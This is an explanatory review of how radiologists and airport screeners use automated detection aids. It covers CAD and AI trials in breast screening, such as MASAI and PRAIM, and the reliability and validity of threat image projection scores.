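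Rianne Hupse of Radboud University Nijmegen Medical Center and colleagues then compared marks shown on request with conventional marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms both ways. Conventional marks, which the readers switched on after a first reading, did not improve their performance. Readers located 57% of the cancers unaided and 62% with marks on request, averaged over false alarm rates of up to 20%. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, sensitivity was 84% with conventional marks and 91% with marks on request, a difference of six cancers in 80.

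This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the readers had relevant training and used both displays. But only the marks shown on request came with a suspicion score, so the score may explain some or all of the benefit. Both Dutch studies also used test sets in which at least a third of the women had cancer.

### Graded marks and certainty scores

A box is either shown or not, although the evidence behind it varies in strength. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, a red triangle appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the marked findings with 60–65% confidence but only 20% of the unmarked findings just below the threshold, even though they could see the confidence figure in both cases.

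Among the radiologists who decided first and rarely changed their minds, the gap was still 15 points (40% compared with 25%), presumably because the findings above the threshold were easier to see. The triangle itself therefore accounts for about 13 of the 28 points, so a tiny difference in the AI's evidence had a large effect on what people reported.

Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, propose a display for satellite and medical images that has no threshold for marking a region. Instead, it highlights regions more strongly the more confident the detector is. They write that experts typically reject boxes, and soft highlighting worked better than boxes in their laboratory experiments. A possible drawback is that people overlook a faint highlight on a real target, since the display does not show how faint a highlight must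 be before they can ignore it.

A certainty score is easier to add to existing software, but its benefits seem modest. The score made no difference in the dot experiments. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that accuracy improved by 2.8% when radiologists saw how certain the AI was together with a heatmap, which colours the areas that influenced the AI. The heatmap alone did not help. Radiologists found it unintuitive because it mostly highlighted the edge of a tumour, while they were looking at the tumour itself. A low score can also do harm by reassuring a reader who was rightly worried, as may have happened in the Nottingham study.

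### Warnings and explanations

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Psychologists at Warwick tested this in three further experiments, each with 40 people who had no training in reading mammograms. Half of the participants read about the benefits of CAD and half about its dangers. In the first experiment, the warning mentioned that boxes could cause people to miss a cancer, but it made no difference.

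In the second experiment, one group received a much stronger warning that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored, while the other group was told to use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and gave fewer false alarms on normal images with a box. They did not miss significantly more of the correctly boxed cancers, and they took no longer to answer. But the warning did not help with cancers that had no box, and the statistical evidence for the two improvements was weak.

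Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When the psychologists lowered the share to 10%, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. None of the experiments included a group without any message, so part of the difference may come from encouraging the other participants to use the boxes. The warning would also be hard to use in practice, because a hospital that bought a detector would be unlikely to tell its radiologists to ignore it, and milder warnings failed.

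Warnings have not done better with radiologists. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some participants a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, but errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Access to a heatmap, or to a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the AI's suggestion, made no significant difference either. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. With 92 people spread over seven groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

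*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* had a similar result for lung scans. After seeing the AI's output, radiologists changed which nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, usually by adding one. Neither the type of introductory tutorial nor the type of AI output significantly affected their assessments.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten nuclear medicine radiologists were more willing to adopt a simulated AI system for assessing the spread of lung cancer when it explained its recommendations. Their willingness to use it is not evidence that explanations reduce errors. Explanations could even increase errors if they make wrong recommendations more convincing.

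### Searching first under time pressure

Searching first has been tried in routine work for far longer than any of the other remedies. American radiologists were supposed to do it throughout the years in which CAD failed to improve their results, but nobody knows how many did.

A busy radiologist has little reason to follow the rule closely. If three in a thousand women have cancer and the software marks three quarters of the cancers, a radiologist who glances at each image and then relies on the marks will encounter an unmarked cancer only about once in 1,300 mammograms. The radiologist may not learn of the miss for a year or more, if at all, but can see the time saved every day.

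Showing the marks immediately may not always make reading faster. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study, radiologists took longer to read chest X-rays when boxes appeared from the start. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research in which immediate CAD output made reading faster and less sensitive. The timing of the marks matters more when people have only seconds per image, as at an airport. Kunar's participants averaged 1.25 seconds on their first answer and another 0.52 seconds on the second.

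Software can withhold the marks until the reader has recorded an answer, but it can't ensure that the reader has searched the image first. In Kunar's first experiment, about 14% of responses came within a fifth of a second, too fast for a proper search. One participant answered that quickly on 82.5% of the trials in the condition with optional boxes. Kunar excluded these responses from the analysis and encouraged participants in the next experiment to search thoroughly. Only about 1% of the data from that experiment had to be excluded. The reported benefit of searching first therefore comes from people who had just been reminded to search thoroughly.

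People who search an image before the marks appear may still search less thoroughly because they expect the marks. Kunar cites a 2019 eye-tracking study by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, in which people examined less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming. Kunar considers the lower miss rate with delayed boxes to be evidence against this "safety net" problem. But participants in that experiment expected boxes with both displays, and no group searched unaided. The result therefore shows that late boxes led to fewer misses than early ones, but it doesn't show whether the first search was as thorough as it would have been without boxes.

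## Why have recent trials of AI in breast screening shown gains?

In several recent trials, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, and one of these trials randomly assigned more than 100,000 women. The new software is more accurate than CAD was and produces far fewer false marks. Screening programmes have also used it differently, for instance to decide which mammograms need a second reader. Most trials changed several of these factors at once, so they can't show how much each contributed.

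### How the Swedish trial used AI

The MASAI trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system. In the AI group, the procedure had five steps:

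1. Transpara scored the mammogram from 1 to 10. The researchers had set the scale so that each score should cover about a tenth of all mammograms.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but read the images without marks.
4. At the end of the reading, the radiologist switched on the marks, which Transpara provided only for scores of 8 and above. Each mark had its own score for the suspicious area.
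5. The radiologist then cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the top 1% of scores, the instruction was to recall unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The researchers showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias", meaning more suspicion of mammograms that were likely to contain cancer and less suspicion of the rest. The radiologists did not simply follow the scores, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top category.

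| | Two readers without AI | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Healthy women recalled | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled almost the same number of healthy women in the groups screened with and without AI, so a looser decision criterion can't explain the gain.

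The final results appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not lead to more interval cancers. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly met their standard for "non-inferior". It does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although the press text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as a reduction due to AI. The difference amounts to 11 women and could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

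The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, those diagnosed in the two years after screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the confidence interval for the difference in interval cancers runs from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer per thousand women. Even 0.70 fewer per thousand would mean only about 37 fewer interval cancers, half the number of extra cancers found at screening. Double reading would presumably have found many of the other extra cancers at a later round, and some may never have caused harm.

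Measured sensitivity can be misleading here, as the results for carcinoma in situ show. Radiologists found 68 of these early growths with AI and 45 without, but Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that sensitivity for them was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. Few of these growths cause symptoms between screening rounds, so those that double reading without AI missed were rarely counted as misses. Levman made the same objection to the studies of CAD.

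The types of cancer found are more encouraging. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small. The number of low-grade in situ growths stayed at three. Earlier treatment could well benefit many of these women, but the next screening round will give a better idea of how many.

The gain also seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim rates of 6.1 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.1 without for the first 80,033 women. Subtracting the interim cancers from the final totals leaves about 94 with AI and just under 60 without among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the AI and trusted it more, although numbers this small could also vary by chance.

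### Alerts in the German programme

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues' *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites but was not randomised. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose between ordinary viewing software and a program with AI. A mammogram was counted in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI program. Vara, which makes the AI program, employed some of the paper's authors.

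The program tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. Radiologists read the rest without marks. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the program had rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert.

Radiologists could choose which program to use, and their choices biased the comparison. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing, and some read the tagged mammograms with AI and then switched to the ordinary software for the more suspicious ones. They had practical reasons, such as a missing zoom function in the AI program. This switching left the control group with more of the mammograms likely to show cancer, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

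After adjustment for the AI's prediction and the pair of radiologists, the detection rate was 6.7 per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment changed recalls even more. The raw rate was higher with AI (4.5% compared with 3.8%), but the adjusted rate was slightly lower (3.7% compared with 3.8%). The researchers tested their method in several ways and got similar results, but the claim that AI found more cancers without extra recalls depends heavily on statistical modelling.

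The record of what happened after each alert is more informative:

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| AI group | 260,739 |
| Alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That probably overstates the alerts' effect, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have spotted some of the cancers. Radiologists may also have dismissed doubtful shadows more readily because they knew an alert would follow. Still, 204 cancers are about 0.8 per thousand women, so the alerts could account for most of the adjusted gain of 1.0 per thousand.

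More than half of PRAIM's gain was in DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per thousand women screened. Invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per thousand, a difference that could be due to chance. The American studies of CAD had also found more DCIS but no clear increase in invasive cancer. MASAI is therefore better evidence than PRAIM that AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers.

### Other trials, including one without a gain

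Some programmes have replaced a person with AI. Eisemann and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. In a Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) had 31,301 women's mammograms read both in the standard way and with AI. In the AI procedure, no person looked at the mammograms the AI rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate by 15.2%, but it also raised the recall rate by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit allowed.

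That is better than simply loosening the criterion for recall, which would normally add recalls of healthy women faster than it added detected cancers. But the gain came only from ordinary mammograms. Detection and recall did not change with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

In Aberdeen, AI served as an extra check after two radiologists had finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI flagged 1,345 of the 10,889 women whom the radiologists had not recalled or had cleared after discussion. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 more cancers. An arbitration panel had already considered and dismissed four of the 11. This arrangement can hardly reduce the number of cancers found, because the radiologists decide before seeing the AI's output and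 the AI cannot cancel a recall.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found no significant gain, although the AI did well. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's AI. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, pairs of professionals made a new decision. Before arbitration, a human reader paired with the AI flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%.

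The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. Their scepticism was partly justified, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location. Recalling those women on the basis of its marks would have been correct only by chance. In 24 other cases, the AI had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators also had to reject thousands of false alarms, and they raised the specificity of the AI-supported team from 88.2% to 96.8%. Replacing the second reader with AI still saved work, but it increased the number of arbitrations by 53%.

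| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Recall rate, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Decides between one and two readers, then shows marks | 5.0, 6.4 | 1.9%, 2.1% |
| PRAIM (adjusted) | Tags normal mammograms and gives alerts | 5.7, 6.7 | 3.8%, 3.7% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one of two readers | 4.5, 4.7 | 2.9%, 2.8% |
| Elías-Cabot and colleagues | Clears low-risk mammograms, supports two readers on the rest | 6.3, 7.3 | 14.8% higher with AI |
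| de Vries and colleagues | Extra check after two readers | 9.7, 10.7 | 4.5%, 5.0% |
| Warren and colleagues | Replaces the second reader before arbitration | 7.6, 7.8 | 4.2%, 3.9% |

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* and found no overall gain in detection (ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Most of those studies simulated the use of AI on old mammograms. Women whom only the AI would have recalled never had the tests that could have confirmed a cancer, so simulations tend to understate what AI can find.

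*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that confounding may have exaggerated the gains. The average gain was 22% in non-randomised studies and 13% in randomised or paired trials, a pattern that confounding would produce. But the 13% average comes from three trials, and its confidence interval runs from a 17% loss to a 55% gain. MASAI's 29% gain is also above both averages. The difference between the averages is therefore weak evidence that the gains are exaggerated.

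### Why did AI do better than CAD?

AI is now good enough to find cancers that radiologists miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, while the first human reader found 43.7% with a specificity of 95.2%. These results give a d′ of about 1.7 for the AI and 1.5 for the reader. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, all of which the original readers had missed. By contrast, CAD had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 hardest cancers in the British trial. A detector that finds what its user overlooks can help far more, as Strigini and colleagues argued in 2003, but the decisions of Warren's arbitrators show that people can lose most of that benefit.

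Radiologists also have fewer false marks to dismiss. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD produced 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found, even on optimistic assumptions. In PRAIM, radiologists saw about 11 alerts for each cancer that the alerts helped them find. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since PRAIM's program gave no alert when the radiologist had already found something suspicious. Withholding those alerts is itself a large improvement, because radiologists only had to consider the AI's assessment when it could change their decision.

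But AI can help even when it raises many false alarms. In Aberdeen, reviewers found 11 extra cancers, looking at 122 flagged mammograms for each one. They dealt with most of the flags in under 30 seconds, often because an earlier mammogram showed the same harmless feature. Reviewers may find it easier to take a rare correct flag seriously in a separate review than when false marks interrupt every reading.

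Giving more attention to higher-risk women probably helped in MASAI too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian comparison, reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers found at screening. If the same was true in the Swedish trial, about one in 13 women with a score of 10 had a cancer that screening found, compared with one in 1,100 of the others. A second reader would then have found very few additional cancers among women with lower scores, which would explain how MASAI could drop so many second readings without finding fewer cancers. The scores also told radiologists when a cancer was fairly likely, which may have counteracted the tendency to miss rare targets.

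Triage cannot be the whole explanation, because radiologists have also found more cancers without it. At a hospital in Córdoba, they still read every mammogram twice but could see the AI's scores and marks. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports 3.2 more cancers per thousand women than in a control group, and a slightly higher recall rate. The confidence interval for the increase in cancers is wide (0.9 to 5.4), and the control group was screened in an earlier period. The study also does not separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks.

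*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a more powerful way to use AI risk scores, which is to select women for a better test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, among women with a normal mammogram but a high AI risk score, those who received an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". This benefit did not depend on radiologists noticing more in the same image.

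The choice of comparison is a weaker explanation for the contrast with CAD. American studies compared CAD with one radiologist, while the European trials compared AI with two, which should make a gain harder to achieve. AI has also helped single readers. In the Korean AI-STREAM study, reviewed by Ciurescu and colleagues, single readers found 5.70 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.01 without, with no change in the recall rate. In an American before-and-after study in Sossavi's review, cancer detection was 7.3 per thousand with AI and 5.9 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

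National differences in recall rates may still affect how much AI helps. Swedish radiologists in MASAI recalled about 2% of women, while those in Lehman's study of CAD recalled about 9%. Radiologists who already recall most women with doubtful findings miss fewer visible cancers, which leaves fewer for software to find. The European trials cannot show whether AI would produce a similar gain in a country with a recall rate of about 9%.

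Because MASAI assigned women at random, the whole procedure probably caused the gain, but the trial can't show how much came from better software, fewer marks or the use of scores. Radiologists also knew which group they were reading for, so they may have tried harder with one than the other. A trial would have to vary triage and marks separately to isolate their effects. Britain's next large trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, will instead test whether AI can replace the second reader, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

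### Did radiologists resist the AI's mistakes?

A better overall result does not mean that radiologists noticed when the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI in MASAI gave a reassuring result for one cancer in ten. The trial's 6.7-point gain in sensitivity could then have come from a 7.4-point gain on the other cancers and no loss on the ones the AI missed. It could also have come from an 11-point gain on the other cancers and a 32-point loss on the missed ones, as large as the loss in the Nottingham eye-tracking study.

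In PRAIM, the AI also assessed the control group's mammograms, but radiologists did not see the results. Among women whose mammograms the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. The "normal" tags may therefore have led them to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 they found after alerts.

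This is weak evidence of harm. The numbers are small and unadjusted, and radiologists had chosen which mammograms to read with AI. They also recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" tags in the AI group (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which is hard to explain if the tags simply reassured the radiologists. They spent less time on these mammograms (a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for those without a tag or alert), but images without suspicious features are also quicker to read.

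*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports more favourable evidence on how people handle AI errors. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. However, the AI was less specific than the human first readers and about equally sensitive, so much of this advantage may have come from rejecting false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower with AI than with a human first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%).

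MASAI's researchers can test the question more directly. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that they are running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. They can then compare how radiologists with and without AI handled mammograms with the same score, including cancers that the AI scored low.

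## What does threat image projection measure, and does it improve detection?

Threat image projection (TIP) measures how often airport screeners notice stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs that software adds to the images of real bags. It tests screeners and does not itself detect threats. The scores are a fair guide to which screeners detect more, if the images are difficult enough and each screener sees enough of them. The evidence that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats is much weaker.

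Airports need a test like this because they seldom learn what their screeners miss. Doctors eventually diagnose many of the cancers that radiologists overlook, but a passenger who carries a knife through a checkpoint has no reason to report it.

### How TIP works

For cabin bags, the procedure has four steps:

1. The system picks a stored image of a prohibited item and merges it into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag at a random position. It does this for between 1% and 4% of bags.
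2. The screener inspects the image as usual and presses a button on suspecting a prohibited item.
3. A message immediately shows whether the image contained a projected item. If the screener fails to respond in time, the message reports a miss.
4. After a hit, the item disappears and the screener examines the same bag again, since the passenger's own belongings still need checking. If the screener pressed the button and there was no projected item, the bag goes to secondary search.

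Some systems show a complete stored image of a bag instead. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that this is impossible at a cabin checkpoint, where screeners can see the passengers and their luggage. Many hold baggage screeners see neither, so they cannot tell that the bag on the screen does not exist. Experts can check complete images in advance and remove any that look wrong. They can also include images of harmless bags to measure false alarms.

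The idea behind threat image projection is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often proposed mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. Like screeners, radar operators could spend hours looking for something that rarely appeared.

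Many countries now require TIP. Britain regulates its use for cabin baggage, and the defence technology company QinetiQ has supported the programme there for more than 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes TIP as on-the-job training that also lets the agency evaluate individual officers. Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must have extra training, and at many airports they must also pass a test before they return to screening. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, so it matters how much of a score is due to luck.

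### How many test images are enough?

Two equally good screeners can get different TIP scores because one happens to receive easy items in half-empty bags and the other difficult items in crowded ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

At a reliability of 0.7, real differences between people account for 70% of the variation in their scores, and chance accounts for the other 30%. Researchers can't observe true scores, so they usually estimate reliability by splitting each person's results in half and calculating how strongly the halves correlate.

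Hofer and Schwaninger compared threat image projection scores from even and odd days for 333 cabin baggage screeners over seven months. The correlation was only 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for all seven. Correlations between successive months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. For 74 hold baggage screeners, whose system used complete stored images, the correlation between even and odd days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

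The researchers suggest two reasons for the contrast. First, cabin screeners detected nearly everything, so their scores hardly differed, while the hold baggage items were harder to detect. Second, each hold baggage item appeared in a fixed place in the same few bags, whereas the difficulty of a cabin image depended on the bag being screened.

The cabin figures also look worse than they should, because each half contained only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a test k times as long as one with reliability r:

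reliability of the longer test = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the length raises the reliability from 0.33 to 0.50 and from 0.58 to 0.73. Even with this correction, the reliability between even and odd days over seven months was well below 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups. Textbooks recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, from 1,199,838 projected items shown to 728 cabin baggage screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport's X-ray machines had no automatic explosives detection, so the scores reflect what the screeners found on their own. The researchers split the results at random 10,000 times, and the reliabilities for different numbers of items closely matched those calculated with the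 formula.

In the first six months, for instance, 93 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison. A dependable comparison takes about four times as many. For 372 items, the formula gives a reliability of 4 × 0.7 / (1 + 3 × 0.7), or 0.90. The table shows how many items each level of reliability required at the start and end of the study, and how many screeners had seen too few.

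| | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items needed, first half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Screeners with too few | 16% | 25% | 52% |
| Items needed, last half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Screeners with too few | 53% | 82% | 100% |

Buser and colleagues conclude that about 100 items are enough for a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate stays below 90%. That was true for the first two and a half years, when the airport needed between 93 and 123 items. Afterwards, screeners detected so many of the items that their hit rates differed little. By the end, fewer than one in five screeners had seen enough items in six months for a reliability of 0.8, the level recommended for decisions about individuals.

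Reliability can fall without individual scores becoming less accurate. A screener who detects 80% of items on average will usually score between 72% and 88% on a set of 100, from chance alone. For one who detects 95%, the range is only about 91% to 99%. The later scores could therefore show that a screener was far above a minimum of, say, 70%, but they were poor for ranking screeners against each other. An airport that uses TIP only to find very weak screeners needs fewer items than one that uses it to pay bonuses to the best.

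### Do TIP scores predict the detection of real items?

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fake images. The best check is a covert test, in which an authorised tester tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. According to Buser and colleagues, an earlier study by Mitroff and others, from 2017, found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one data set and none in another.

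Buser's group compared TIP scores with results from just under 1,200 covert tests of cabin baggage screening (the paper gives both 1,184 and 1,194). Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. The odds of finding it were about 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the TIP hit rate (95% confidence interval roughly 1.25 to 1.72). If an average screener passes 79% of covert tests, one whose TIP score is a standard deviation higher would pass about 85%, and one a standard deviation lower about 72%.

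That difference is useful, but other factors account for most of the outcome. Test difficulty mattered much more. In the researchers' model, with other conditions equal, a screener who finds 82% of items in the easiest tests would find only about 35% in the hardest.

TIP's great practical advantage over covert tests is that it produces far more results per screener. The airport had only about 2.5 covert tests per screener over the four years, while TIP provided an average of 345 results per screener every six months. An average screener has roughly an even chance of passing three covert tests in a row, so a perfect record on so few tests is very weak evidence of exceptional skill.

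The researchers counted projected items from the six months before and the six months after each covert test, so "predict" slightly overstates the result. Screeners who did well on one test also tended to do well on the other at about the same time, but this doesn't show that an airport could use last year's scores to forecast next year's failures.

TIP scores also overstate how many real threats screeners would find. At the airport in Buser's study, the hit rate was higher for projected items than in covert tests. The researchers warn that a screener with a TIP score of 90% should not be expected to detect 90% of actual threats. But the covert test rate isn't the true detection rate either, because it depends on how difficult the testers make their attempts.

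One reason to be careful with the best-known American results is that the tests were difficult. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017 it reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, and the testers knew a good deal about security procedures. The results are alarming evidence of what a well-prepared person could have got past a checkpoint at the time, but they do not show how often screeners missed threats visible in their X-ray images.

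### Hits without false alarms

A more basic problem with TIP for cabin bags is that it records hits but not false alarms, so a screener may score high simply by flagging more bags. Two equally able screeners, each with a d′ of 2.5, would have hit rates of 67% and 89% if the first gave false alarms on 2% of harmless bags and the second on 10%. The TIP report would make the second look far better, and an airport might send the first for retraining.

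Screeners differ widely in how readily they press the button. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study, some pressed it for almost none of the bags without a projected item, while one pressed it for 19% of them. These figures are not false alarm rates, because they include bags in which the screener had found a real prohibited item. At the airport in Buser's study, many rejected bags contained liquids or electronics that the passenger should have taken out.

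The lack of false-alarm data also weakens the evidence from covert tests. A screener who is quick to call for a search will detect more projected items and more real ones. The correlation between the two scores could therefore come partly from differences in the decision criterion, even among screeners with the same ability. A cautious screener may be as useful as a perceptive one to an airport concerned only with finding bombs, but will cause longer queues.

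The criterion can also change during a shift. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes two studies in which longer screening periods changed people's readiness to report a threat but did not make them worse at distinguishing threats from harmless items. A hit rate that falls during a session might therefore look like fatigue when the screener has only become less willing to stop a bag.

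### Unrealistic images and familiar items

Some projected items look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 TIP images from their airport. After correction for how the researchers chose the images, 24% had visible artefacts, such as an item that seemed to pass through a solid object or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The screeners judged 26% of the images to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying in plain view. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of the two problems, with a rate of 8% for items projected into bags and suitcases and 65% for items projected among loose belongings in a tray.

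If screeners learned to look for these flaws, their scores would be a poor measure of how well they detect real threats. A follow-up by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, suggests that this is a small problem. They showed the 600 images to 83 other screeners, mixed with many harmless ones, and estimated how each feature affected detection. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, but items at an odd angle were easier. The researchers calculate that without such artefacts, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

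The simplicity of the bags made a much bigger difference. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of bags with few contents and little dense material, detection was about 10 percentage points lower. That is close to the gap between TIP scores of about 90% and a covert test result of 79%, although those figures may come from two different airports. An airport that wants more realistic scores should therefore focus more on whether the system keeps putting items in nearly empty trays than on whether the items look pasted in.

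Screeners may also come to recognise the stored items. The airport in Buser's study had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every item shown from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images every year. If the libraries had no items in common, they held about 500 items, and an average screener would have seen each one five or six times over the four years. That is too few viewings to explain high scores by rote memory alone, but familiarity could have contributed to the rise in hit rates. So could training and experience, and the researchers could not separate these explanations. If familiarity was responsible, the airport's scores would have improved while its ability to stop a new kind of bomb stayed the same.

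### Does TIP make screeners better?

TIP could improve detection because people tend to miss rare targets, and projected items make threats more common from the screener's point of view. When targets are rare, people apply a stricter criterion. They also look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. TIP's messages also give screeners feedback on their performance, which they almost never get from real threats, and that may keep them motivated.

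Laboratory experiments give this argument some support. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment published in 2007 by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of them with a target. Ten times during the task, the researchers inserted a burst of 40 images, half of them with a target, and told participants whether their answers were right. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. They also gave more false alarms, so d′ stayed about the same. Two later studies, one with cervical cancer screeners and one with baggage screeners, found that such bursts also increased d′.

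Chen and Howe tested whether inserted targets could replace a second reader. In their experiments, pairs of people searched artificial images for a letter or a simulated tumour, and a reviewer settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. The extra images made people more willing to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that they raised d′ above that of the pairs. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. This is only limited evidence against TIP, because matching two people is harder than improving on one.

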